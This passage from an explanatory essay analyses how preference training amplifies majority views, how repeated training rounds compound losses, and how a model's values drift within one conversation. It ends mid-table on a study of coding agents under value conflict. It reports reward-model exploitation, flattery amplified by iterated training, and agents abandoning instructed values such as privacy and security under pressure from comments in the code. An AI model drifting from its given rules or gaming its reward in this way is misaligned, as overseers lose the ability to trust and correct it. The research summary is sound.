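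Nikolic presents this as a hypothesis. Studies link moral distress to leaving, but nobody has shown that it is distributed as he describes or that it lowers a workforce's moral standards over time. There are also opposing influences, since medicine attracts people with a sense of vocation, and good mentors and managers can help them keep it. He proposes following clinicians in several hospitals for two to three years to see whether those with the most residue leave more often and whether a group's moral sensitivity falls with time in the job. Researchers would also need to compare each person's first and last scores. If a team's average fell but the scores of those who stayed did not, departures would explain the drop. A fall in those scores too could mean that the work is changing the people who stay.

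### How stable adults' values are

Studies that follow the same adults for years show little sign that values erode in the general population. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) surveyed almost 4,000 New Zealanders over three years and found that people who rated a value higher than other participants did at the start mostly still did so at the end. That ranking would stay the same even if everyone's rating of kindness fell by one point, so researchers also compare average ratings, which usually shift only a little over a few years.

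Values sometimes change, particularly when people's lives change. Bardi and colleagues (2009) found that when one value became more important to someone, conflicting values tended to become less important. Erosion would produce this pattern if choosing one value over another strengthened the first and weakened the second. But moving to a new country or starting a different job could also produce it, without the person repeatedly choosing one value over the other.

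Most adults probably compromise on something they value every week, so such stability would be surprising if ordinary losses compounded quickly. This stability is weaker evidence about people under unusual pressure, such as nurses in a pandemic, who are only a small part of a national sample. The questionnaires also measure how important people say a value is in general. Reeck and Ariely's constant cheaters would probably still have rated honesty highly, since they disapproved of cheating as much as anyone while they did it.

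## What one round of preference training does to minority opinions

Researchers who study nurses and doctors have to separate the effects of compromise from everything else in a person's life. Preference training of a language model is easier to analyse because developers state exactly what it should maximise. Anyone who knows how opinion is split among the raters can therefore calculate the split that ideal training would produce in the model. With common settings, a view that 40% of raters hold ends up in about 2% of the model's replies.

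### How 60-40 becomes 98-2

Suppose a hundred people compare a blunt review of a poem with a gentle one. Sixty prefer the blunt review, so the other forty hold a minority opinion. Developers fit a reward to these judgments, then train the model to earn as much reward as it can, minus a penalty for straying from the reference model. The strength of the penalty is β (beta). DPO skips the separate reward model but aims at the same result, which follows in four steps:

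1. Developers usually fit rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the odds that a rater prefers one reply to another at e raised to the difference between their rewards. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, so the blunt review's reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.
2. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.
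3. Shifting probability towards the blunt review earns more reward but also raises the penalty. The two effects balance when the log odds of a blunt review have risen above the reference model's by 0.41/β.
4. The trained model's odds of being blunt are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β).

The same reasoning works for any number of replies. The ideal model gives each reply a probability proportional to

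reference probability × e^(reward/β)

If the reference model is neutral, with a 50% chance of each review, the trained model gives the majority's reply this often:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Raters split 51-49 | Raters split 60-40 | Raters split 80-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

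Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

A stronger penalty pulls the model towards the reference model, which may not match the raters. With β at 2 and a neutral reference model, the share of blunt reviews falls to 55%. If the reference model is blunt only 20% of the time, the trained model is blunt 27% of the time with β at 1 and 94% with β at 0.1.

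Training weakens the minority view here, although none of the forty raters changed their minds. The effect doesn't compound because the model trains only once, on fixed judgments and against a fixed reference.

The calculation also leaves out how strongly each rater feels. *MixDPO* (2026) criticises standard preference training for treating all comparisons as equally important, which lets the most common preferences dominate. The result is still 98-2 even if the forty would find a blunt review devastating and the sixty only slightly prefer one.

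### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They show that without any penalty, the model would give the majority's reply every time, even if preferences were split 51-49.

Xiao and colleagues mainly attribute collapse to a lopsided reference model. If the reference model writes the gentle review 99% of the time, then with β at 1 the trained model is blunt only 1.5% of the time, even though 60% of raters prefer bluntness. Here the majority view nearly disappears. They discuss the effect of a small β in an appendix. They add that reward models often overfit their training data, and that β may then help by correcting the scale of the rewards.

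They looked for lopsided reference models in practice using two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they generated two replies to the same prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all the probability, while the reward model was much more even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if every word had a 50% chance, a ten-word reply would be about a thousand times as likely as a twenty-word one. But two replies that express the same opinion in different words could have equally lopsided probabilities, so the result is weak evidence that the reference models favoured particular opinions.

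Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across many replies, to preserve the raters' split. In theory this reproduces a 60-40 split exactly, but a model with nothing tying it to the reference model sometimes wrote nonsense, in one case repeating the word "thank" over and over. They therefore apply the bonus only to replies that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

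This version reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where zero is a perfect match. Much of the mismatch remained, and the Llama model's text became somewhat less fluent by a standard measure. The experiments also can't confirm the effect of a small β, because Xiao and colleagues rescaled the rewards they used for comparison whenever they changed β.

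### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which has one part that encourages varied replies and another that encourages replies the reference model is likely to produce. Since β controls the strength of both parts, developers who lower it to let the model learn more from raters also remove most of the encouragement to vary.

Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the first job its own setting, α (alpha). The odds of a blunt review become

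(reference odds)^(β/α) × 1.5^(1/α)

With α at 1 and a neutral reference, the model keeps the 60-40 split for any β. Even if the reference model is blunt only 20% of the time, setting α to 1 and β to 0.1 makes the trained model blunt 57% of the time. That is much closer to the raters' 60% than the 27% or 94% under the standard penalty.

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on versions of Mistral-7B, another small model. When they asked for short stories about a doctor, the model trained with ordinary DPO kept giving the doctor the same name and gender. Developers can get more variety from a finished model by raising its temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, but the text soon fills with errors. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality on all nine combinations of measures. It also beat ordinary DPO by 10% on hard school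 mathematics problems when the model had 128 attempts at each, though ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium problems.

The best results came from settings between standard training and full proportionality, because quality fell as α approached 1. So the method can restore a 60-40 split in theory, but developers may have to accept worse replies to get it.

### Whether the penalty causes the loss

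Other researchers think the KL penalty slows collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the penalty merely opposes it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports this. The variety of a model's outputs kept declining without the penalty, while a reasonably capable model trained with it kept some variety but did less well on its training task.

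The formula fits this second account better, since removing the penalty turns a 98-2 split into 100-0. Slocum and colleagues are right that the usual penalty is a poor way to preserve a split, but the minority view shrinks because training maximises reward.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by how often the model already produces it. Outcomes then appear in proportion to their rewards, so rewards of 6 and 4 would produce a 60-40 split. This resembles the voting rules that divide a party's weight by its past wins.

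Actual training may reduce variety more than the formula implies. If two replies earn the same reward, the formula keeps them in the reference model's proportions, but a real model may be unable to represent the ideal mix. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that such a model will settle on fewer of the acceptable replies as the penalty weakens.

### Default views and views on request

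A narrow default does less harm if the model can still take another view when a user asks. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. They tested whether training a model towards one view damages its ability to take others.

The researchers trained three models to favour one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours personal independence and one that favours the group. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to. In the runs that used DPO or reinforcement learning, this ability declined more when the penalty was weaker.

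In most of these failures, the model also couldn't identify which answer matched the view it had been told to adopt. Dierking and colleagues then gave Llama-3.1 a little extra training in matching answers to views, without telling it to adopt either view. Its success at following instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers stayed largely the same. An adviser like this would no longer recognize which verdicts are gentle, but could quickly relearn how to recognize them and be gentle on request.

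The main experiments used examples that all favoured one side, so the change in default answers was the expected result of the training. They don't test whether a 60-40 split becomes 98-2. Liu and colleagues trained models on mixed opinions, and in their results the majority's share grew even with supervised fine-tuning alone, which would ideally copy the mixture.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a correction in which developers choose how often each view should appear and penalise the model for departing from that mix. They prove that no view in the mix would disappear, however weak the usual penalty became, although a view that earned much less reward could still become very rare. In two preliminary tests, the method moved a small model's answers closer to the chosen mix.

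### Why ordinary preference data may barely change values

The formula applies to opinions only if the replies that raters compare express different opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that the replies often don't. The researchers followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, asking them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

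Supervised fine-tuning set most of the models' stances. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, one Llama model's share of neutral replies about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and the shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the same model's share of supportive replies rose by 15 points instead. The difference is largely due to the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

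Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances much less. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected replies took similar stances and differed mainly in style, such as length or tone. Exceptions included a 27-point rise in support for action on climate change in one run.

If raters only ever choose between two equally blunt reviews, the reward contains no information about bluntness, and the formula leaves the reference model's split unchanged for any β. But a small accidental difference in bluntness could still matter. If the chosen review happened to be the blunter one 52% of the time, a model that started evenly split would give blunt reviews 69% of the time with β at 0.1.

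Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs of replies, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, to test whether preference training could change values at all. When the supportive reply was always preferred, DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points. SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, raised it by 15. PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, had no effect.

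The PPO result shows another limit of the formula, which describes where training would end if it fully succeeded. With such one-sided data and a β of only 0.05, the formula predicts an almost complete shift. Bhatia and colleagues think the penalty kept the model from shifting that far. But they also set PPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to a twentieth of DPO's, so the model may have had too little training.

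PPO did affect models that started from Alpaca. When the opposing reply always won, opposition rose by 16 to 54 points, depending on the topic. However, the paper reports identical shifts for two models, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

### When a sharper majority is an improvement

Amplifying the majority can help when a question has one right answer. Suppose a client asks the adviser whether the figures in his business plan add up, and each of a hundred raters independently has a 60% chance of picking the correct reply. The majority will almost certainly be right, while a model that copied the raters' split would be wrong 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept this point. In one dataset they used, raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, and much of that disagreement may be random error.

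Giving the most popular answer almost every time is more of a problem when raters want different things. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage and the rest are divided among three other policies. A model that named the minimum wage 99% of the time would hide most of the disagreement.

Copying the split at random has drawbacks too. A fragile poet could get the blunt review by chance, and a client who asked the same question twice might get opposite answers. Dierking and colleagues avoid the second problem by applying their mix across all the prompts on a subject instead of to each prompt separately. To avoid the first, the model would need to find out what kind of review the poet wants.

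### A split among people and a split within one adviser

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and equal stakes, the adviser always chooses candour, so a hundred advisers like her would split 100-0, not 60-40. A 60-40 split could come from two opposed camps or from people who are each torn between the two values. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a proof that researchers can't tell from comparisons between two replies which types of rater made them. Researchers would need rankings of three or more replies.

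Preference training on one adviser's judgments could even strengthen her minority value. Suppose half her clients are fragile and half are sturdy, and she prefers the gentle review for 70% of the fragile ones and 10% of the sturdy ones, or 40% overall. If the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of client, then with β at 0.1 and a neutral reference, the trained model gives gentle reviews to almost all fragile clients and almost no sturdy ones, which raises the overall share to 50%. If the reward model can't distinguish them, it learns only that she prefers gentle reviews 40% of the time, and the trained model gives them to about 2% of clients, fragile or not.

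## What several rounds of training do

Developers usually train a model more than once, often collecting fresh preferences each time. The formula from the last section also applies to repeated rounds. They either change nothing or gradually remove the minority view, depending on which model serves as the reference.

### Fixed and moving references

If 60% of raters prefer the blunt review, one round of ideal training multiplies the reference model's odds of writing one by 1.5^(1/β). If β is 1 and the original model writes blunt reviews half the time, the first round raises that share to 60%.

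If developers keep the original model as the reference, the second round has the same rewards and the same penalty as the first, and so the same optimum. The model stays at 60% however often they repeat the training. If each round's model becomes the next reference, every round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. After n rounds the odds are

1.5ⁿ

For other values of β, the exponent after n rounds is n/β. Ten rounds with β at 1 therefore bring the majority view to 98%, the same as one round with β at 0.1. A stronger penalty (a higher β) only delays the loss. The majority view takes ten rounds to reach 88% with β at 2, compared with five rounds with β at 1.

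| Round | Blunt reviews, fixed reference | Blunt reviews, moving reference | Blunt reviews, moving reference and raters who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 77% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 84% | 96% |
| 5 | 60% | 88% | 99.8% |

If the reference moves each round and the raters keep splitting 60-40, the odds of a gentle review fall by a third every round, much like the percentage shifts in the earlier models. The losses add up, but one doesn't cause the next, because the raters' preference is equally strong each time.

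The last column adds the assumption that, before each new round, the raters have grown used to the model and their own split has moved to match its latest replies. A blunter model then makes the raters blunter, and they make the next model blunter still, so the loss compounds.

### Training for one aim and then another

Developers often train for different aims in turn, such as helpfulness first and harmlessness second. With a moving reference, the formula predicts that the order won't matter, because each stage adds its own amount to the logarithm of the odds and the total is the same in any order.

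In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in two stages, using four datasets and both orders. The model from the first stage served as the reference for the second. For each aim, they measured a margin, which is how much more strongly the trained model favours the better of two replies than the base model does.

On HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, the helpfulness margin fell by 69%, from 0.73 to 0.23, after harmlessness training. When helpfulness training came second, the harmlessness margin fell by 24%. Both margins stayed above zero, so the second stage weakened the first aim without removing it.

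The final margins suggest that the order is not important, even though those two percentages make it look important. The table compares these margins with a simple prediction that adds together the effects of training on each aim alone.

| Dataset and aim | Effect of its own training | Effect of the other training | Predicted sum | Result if trained first | Result if trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
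| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.92 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 14.07 | 1.32 | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| UltraFeedback, instruction-following | 8.20 | 6.15 | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
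| UltraFeedback, honesty | 5.33 | 7.47 | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

The sums are fairly close to the results for both training orders. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by about 0.5 whether or not helpfulness training had come first. Coherence and the PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness margin depended more on the order.

The table also helps explain two of the more encouraging results. Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF had a very strong training signal, and its margin rose from 14.07 to 16.93 after helpfulness training. But helpfulness training alone also raised the harmlessness margin on that dataset, so the second stage didn't oppose the first, and the result can't show that a strong value survives opposition. In UltraFeedback, instruction-following and honesty both gained because training on either one improved the other.

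An average margin can rise even when the model gets worse on some pairs. After harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin roughly doubled, but the share of pairs on which the model did better than the base model fell from 67% to 57%. In HH-RLHF, when helpfulness came first, the later harmlessness training weakened the model's preference on most of the helpfulness pairs, especially those it had been most confident about.

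Helpfulness declined in HH-RLHF even though the data contained almost no direct conflicts. Fewer than 1% of the prompts appeared in both the helpfulness and harmlessness sets, and no pair of replies had opposite labels in the two. This is closer to forgetting than to erosion. Similarly, an adviser who spent a year giving candid feedback on spreadsheets might become less kind to poets without ever having chosen candour over kindness.

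### What near-orthogonal updates mean

Bhandari and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. A gradient is the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If harmlessness training worked by reversing helpfulness training, the gradients for the two aims would point in nearly opposite directions, close to 180 degrees apart. In all eight runs, they were nearly at right angles, with an average angle between 88 and 91 degrees. The overall change made in the second stage was also nearly at right angles to the parameters that the first stage had produced.

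Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the model drifts as it stops seeing examples of the first aim, or that one aim has a stronger signal. They conclude that direct opposition between the aims is probably not the main cause.

The angles are weak evidence for any particular explanation. The researchers trained a small add-on to the model with about 84 million parameters, and two directions picked at random in a space with that many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The angles were also about the same in UltraFeedback, where both aims gained, and in HH-RLHF, where the first aim lost. A developer therefore can't use them to predict which value a new round of training will damage.

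### Five training paths

Liu and colleagues tested how the training method changes the result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B on the 11 mixtures of survey answers described earlier, using pairs of groups that differed in party, education or religion. One group's share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

Every path began with supervised fine-tuning, and some continued with DPO, GRPO or both. In the main comparison, every stage before the last used balanced data, so the last stage usually started from a model with no strong preference.

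The minority supplied an average of 25% of the answers in the data, excluding the balanced mixture and the two extremes. Its share of the trained models' answers, averaged across the models and groups, was lower on every path.

| Training path | Minority share of the model's answers |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 8% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 16% |
| Supervised, then DPO, then GRPO | 21% |
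| Supervised, then GRPO, then DPO | 12% |

These figures come from survey questions that the training data had covered in different words. On questions it hadn't covered, the models moved towards the majority less than the data did, so on average there was no amplification. Amplification also largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

Part of the effect comes from counting only each model's most probable answer. A model that gave the majority's answer a 60% probability on every question would count as siding with the majority every time. The adviser with fixed weights likewise chooses candour in every equal-stakes case. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on all five paths, most of all for supervised fine-tuning, but remained positive overall.

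The order of DPO and GRPO made a large difference. DPO makes a model confident in its answers, even when the data are balanced, so a later GRPO stage has little variation to reward. The 21% in the table may therefore reflect a failure to learn from the final mixture more than any protection for the minority. These runs used GRPO without a penalty for straying from the reference model, so maximising the reward would have meant giving the majority's answer every time, but training stopped well before the model reached that point.

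### Undoing a preference

If a path learns little from new data, it should also have trouble removing an old preference. To test this, Liu and colleagues first trained 11 versions of each model on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. The Llama versions ranged from never siding with the Democratic majority to siding with it 99% of the time. The researchers then varied the final-stage data to look for a mixture that would return each version to an even split.

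A second round of supervised fine-tuning always worked with a mixture in which each side supplied between 40% and 60% of the answers. DPO needed more opposing data the stronger the initial preference was, and a clear majority of opposing answers to reverse an extreme one. A balanced mixture left the preference almost unchanged, as the formula predicts, because a 50-50 split gives both answers the same reward and the odds stay the same as the reference model's.

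For some versions, no mixture worked at all.

| Training path | Llama versions never rebalanced, out of 11 | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised, then DPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| Supervised, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Supervised, then GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Training with DPO before GRPO produced the least amplification, but the starting preference also had the strongest influence on this path. A developer who chose it to protect a minority opinion might struggle to restore that opinion if an earlier stage had already suppressed it. Supervised fine-tuning amplifies more but is easier to correct.

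### Preferences with different histories

Two models can give similar answers and still respond differently to attempts to change those answers. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that had different first stages of training but all ended up favouring Democratic answers, then tried to make them switch sides. The table gives the share of Democratic answers that switched in models with two stages of training.

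| Preference after the first stage | When told to give the other side's answer | When researchers scaled back the final stage's changes | After further training on opposing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Models that had once favoured Republican answers were the hardest to sway with an instruction, but scaling back their latest training often restored the old preference. After three stages, training these models further on opposing answers switched 83% of their answers, compared with 28% for models that had favoured Democratic answers from the start.

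An ordinary list of verdicts would not show this path dependence. Suppose two advisers both favour candour in 80% of cases, but one favoured kindness until last year's training. A small change could bring kindness back in that adviser and have no effect on the other.

### Models trained on their own outputs

Two or three stages can't show what happens over a long series of rounds. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran many more in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a model a trait by fine-tuning it on a few examples, used its replies to train the next model, and repeated the cycle. The seven traits included flattery, hopelessness, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism they called "lucky". Another language model scored each trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplified if the score rose by at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later.

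With supervised fine-tuning, each cycle trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the previous model's replies. Traits mostly held steady or faded. In one set-up, the lucky trait grew when the researchers started with 24 examples but almost vanished with 26. When they repeated several of the runs in which a trait had grown, using new random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of the 170 attempts that kept the first trained model and in only 1 of the 170 that retrained it.

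The researchers then trained models on free-form documents instead of chat replies, to imitate learning from internet text on a small scale. They found 12 cases of amplification in 270 runs, or about 4%.

Pólya's urn helps explain why imitation alone rarely amplifies a trait. If a model writes gentle reviews 40% of the time and the next model faithfully copies a sample of them, the expected share stays at 40%. Chance can still shift the share when the sample is small. It typically differs from 40% by about nine percentage points in a sample of 30, but by only about one and a half in a sample of 1,000. In the clearest document examples, traits grew with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or faded with 50. Chance alone would push traits up as often as down, but traits faded more often than they grew, which suggests that imitation also loses some of the trait.

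Preference training gave a different result. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues used the latest model's replies as the chosen ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. When DPO continued from the latest model, traits reliably grew. A mystical, effusive style that the researchers called "bliss" grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice barely grew. When every cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

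The derivation accounts for part of this. A model that continues from the last cycle also uses that cycle's model as its reference, so each shift adds to the ones before. But the formula alone doesn't explain why restarting worked so well. Suppose the original model gives a lucky reply half the time and the latest model gives one 60% of the time. In pairs with one lucky reply and one ordinary one, the lucky reply is chosen 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, full training would make even a restarted model give lucky replies 98% of the time.

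The restarted models made no such jump, probably because the training was brief. Most DPO cycles trained the model just once on each of 40 to 160 pairs, so a cycle could move it only a short way towards the optimum. These short steps add up when training continues from one cycle to the next, but restarting discards them. The lucky trait grew a little after restarts when the researchers used a large dataset and kept the learning rate high, though it stopped growing after the second cycle. Restarting may therefore offer less protection when each cycle is long.

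When the researchers repeatedly trained one model on its own documents, continuing from the last model each round instead of restarting, they found no clear amplification.

Strong amplification also tended to damage the model's writing. One model ended up producing mostly emojis. The models trained with DPO stayed more coherent, but in some runs their sentences became much shorter. A developer would probably notice the emojis, but might not notice that a model had become more flattering if it still wrote well.

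### What short runs on small models can show

Most of these experiments used models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Roe and colleagues ran their main DPO tests on one with 4 billion. Experiments of this size can show that an effect exists and whether it has the form a formula predicts, but not how large it would be in a leading developer's system, where training uses far more data and combines many aims in the same round.

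The number of rounds is a more basic limit. A two-stage experiment can show that later training weakens an earlier value, but not that the losses compound. In the first table of this section, steady and compounding losses give the same results for the first two rounds, 60% and then 69%, and differ only in the third. Bhandari and colleagues also changed the aim between stages, so no value lost more than once.

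Roe and colleagues ran enough training cycles to address this question, but they implanted only one trait in each model, and the data always favoured it. They did not measure what happens to a competing value that keeps losing. Bliss or misanthropy also grew because the researchers had chosen a rule that preferred the latest model's replies, and no real users were asked to make that choice.

A more direct test would keep the raters' preference for blunt over gentle reviews at 60-40 for five or more rounds and track the log odds of the model writing a blunt review. A straight rising line would mean steady loss of the gentle style, and an upward curve would mean the loss was compounding. If the developers used the same reference model in every round, the line should level off after the first.

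### Feedback between users and models

Real raters' views may change, because many of them already use the models they rate. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that models learn people's opinions, repeat them back, and then learn them again as if they were new evidence. Over time, people would become more confident and less varied in their views, and some false beliefs could become permanent.

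Their mathematical model has a group of users and one AI adviser, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each step works as follows:

1. Every user makes a noisy measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate.
2. The AI combines all the users' estimates and sends the result back.
3. The users treat that result as independent information, although it already contains their own earlier views.

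Everyone therefore counts the same evidence more than once. Let N be the number of participants, including the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI. The group locks in a false estimate if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, the condition for lock-in holds if both levels of trust are above 0.1. When the condition isn't met, new measurements outweigh the repetition and the group finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

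The model concerns a question with a right answer, and there may be no correct weight for kindness, but the double counting could still happen with values. If raters prefer blunt reviews partly because they have read so many from the model being trained, their ratings look like new support for bluntness. This is the feedback in the last column of the first table.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the whole group's views. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the range. But the researchers told them how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so real people might be harder to persuade.

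The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in real users' messages in WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

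Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence. A new version may attract different tasks, and people can write about fewer topics without changing their opinions. The data also can't show whether any change in users' views shaped the next model.

### Who selects the training data

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs for training, and the public then selects which of the new model's outputs to keep and share, which determines what is available for the next round. Suppose the owner likes blunt and balanced reviews equally, and the public likes gentle and balanced ones equally. Only balanced reviews survive in the long run, because even a small disadvantage in each round compounds until the others disappear.

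If the two sides have no favourite in common, the owner's favourites survive and the public can only choose among them. Falahati and colleagues prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can do all three of the following:

- keep the outputs that only one side ranks highest
- give both sides equal influence
- reach the same result from any starting model

The proof assumes that preferences never change, that each model learns its data perfectly, and that selected outputs eventually swamp the original data.

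*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for training data selected with several rewards. The mix of outputs settles at a weighted Nash bargaining solution, the same kind of compromise that gave kindness 40% of the adviser's decisions in the section on fairness. In the paper's experiments, variety declined quickly when one aim dominated the selection. A minority value might therefore survive many rounds if one of the rewards used to select the data continues to favor it.

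### Restarting from the original model

Roe and colleagues suggest that developers limit how many rounds of DPO build on one another. A developer could return to the original model before each round, so that small shifts in its parameters can't accumulate.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied how repeated training affects a related problem, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better replies. They trained a small model for four rounds, each time collecting new preferences from a larger model that stood in for human raters. Some runs restarted each round from the original fine-tuned model, some continued from the latest model, and others started from a blend of earlier models. Restarting was reliable but limited how much the model could improve. Models trained from the other starting points often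 failed to recover from mistakes in early rounds.

A restart also discards good changes. If the adviser had learned from her clients that some of her kindness was condescending, going back to last year's habits would undo that lesson. Developers can reduce this loss by keeping the old preference data and training on all of it again. Wolf and colleagues found that combining the data from every round worked much better than the other methods they tried.

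Restarting from the original model doesn't remove preferences from the data either. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, some traits lasted for 20 cycles even though every cycle began with the original model, because the previous cycle's model had written the training examples. Such examples can pass on a preference without mentioning it. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite political or religious leanings answer 5,000 ordinary task questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the leanings of the models that trained them, even when the questions were school mathematics problems.

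## Value conflicts within a long task or conversation

Training changes a model's parameters, but a model's behaviour can also shift during a single conversation while its parameters stay fixed. Each reply depends on the text so far, including the model's instructions, other people's messages and its own earlier replies.

Suppose the AI assistant that took over the adviser's clients starts every conversation with weights of 0.6 for candour and 0.4 for kindness. One client brings ten poems, and the assistant is blunt about the first nine. Before judging the tenth, it rereads its nine blunt verdicts, and language models tend to continue the pattern of a text. It may also reread the client's arguments that poets need toughening up. If all this shifts the effective weights to 0.8 for candour and 0.2 for kindness, the assistant will be blunt about the tenth poem even if the hurt is three times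 the benefit. In a new conversation, it would put kindness first in the same case.

This kind of decline lasts only as long as the text that caused it stays in the model's context. It could last much longer if the model saves notes that it reads in later conversations, or hands its records to another agent. Researchers can edit or delete the history and see whether the effect disappears, which they can't do with a person.

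Goal drift is an AI agent's growing departure, during a task, from the goal or rule it was given, and it often has nothing to do with values. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases where a temporary subgoal displaces the main task, as when a checking agent accepts only answers that are beyond doubt. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes agents whose later text no longer contains the goal from agents that still have access to the goal but lose track of what it refers to. An assistant that had lost its instruction to be kind could make the same decisions as one that had come to care less about kindness.

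### Coding agents under pressure

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested whether drift depends on which values are in conflict. They gave coding agents an instruction that favoured one value over another, then asked for 12 pieces of code in random order. Each piece required a choice between the two values:

- Utility or privacy: send on users' full records, or anonymise them first.
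- Convenience or security: write test passwords into the code, or keep them out.
- Efficiency or security: skip a repeated identity check to save time, or perform it.

For each pair, some runs favoured the first value and others the second. In half the conditions, comments in the code argued against the instruction. Some read like a friendly tip from a colleague, others like a formal notice about regulators. Three models completed ten runs in each condition, 360 runs in all. The table summarises the results of the runs with these comments.

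| Instruction favoured | Comments favoured | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
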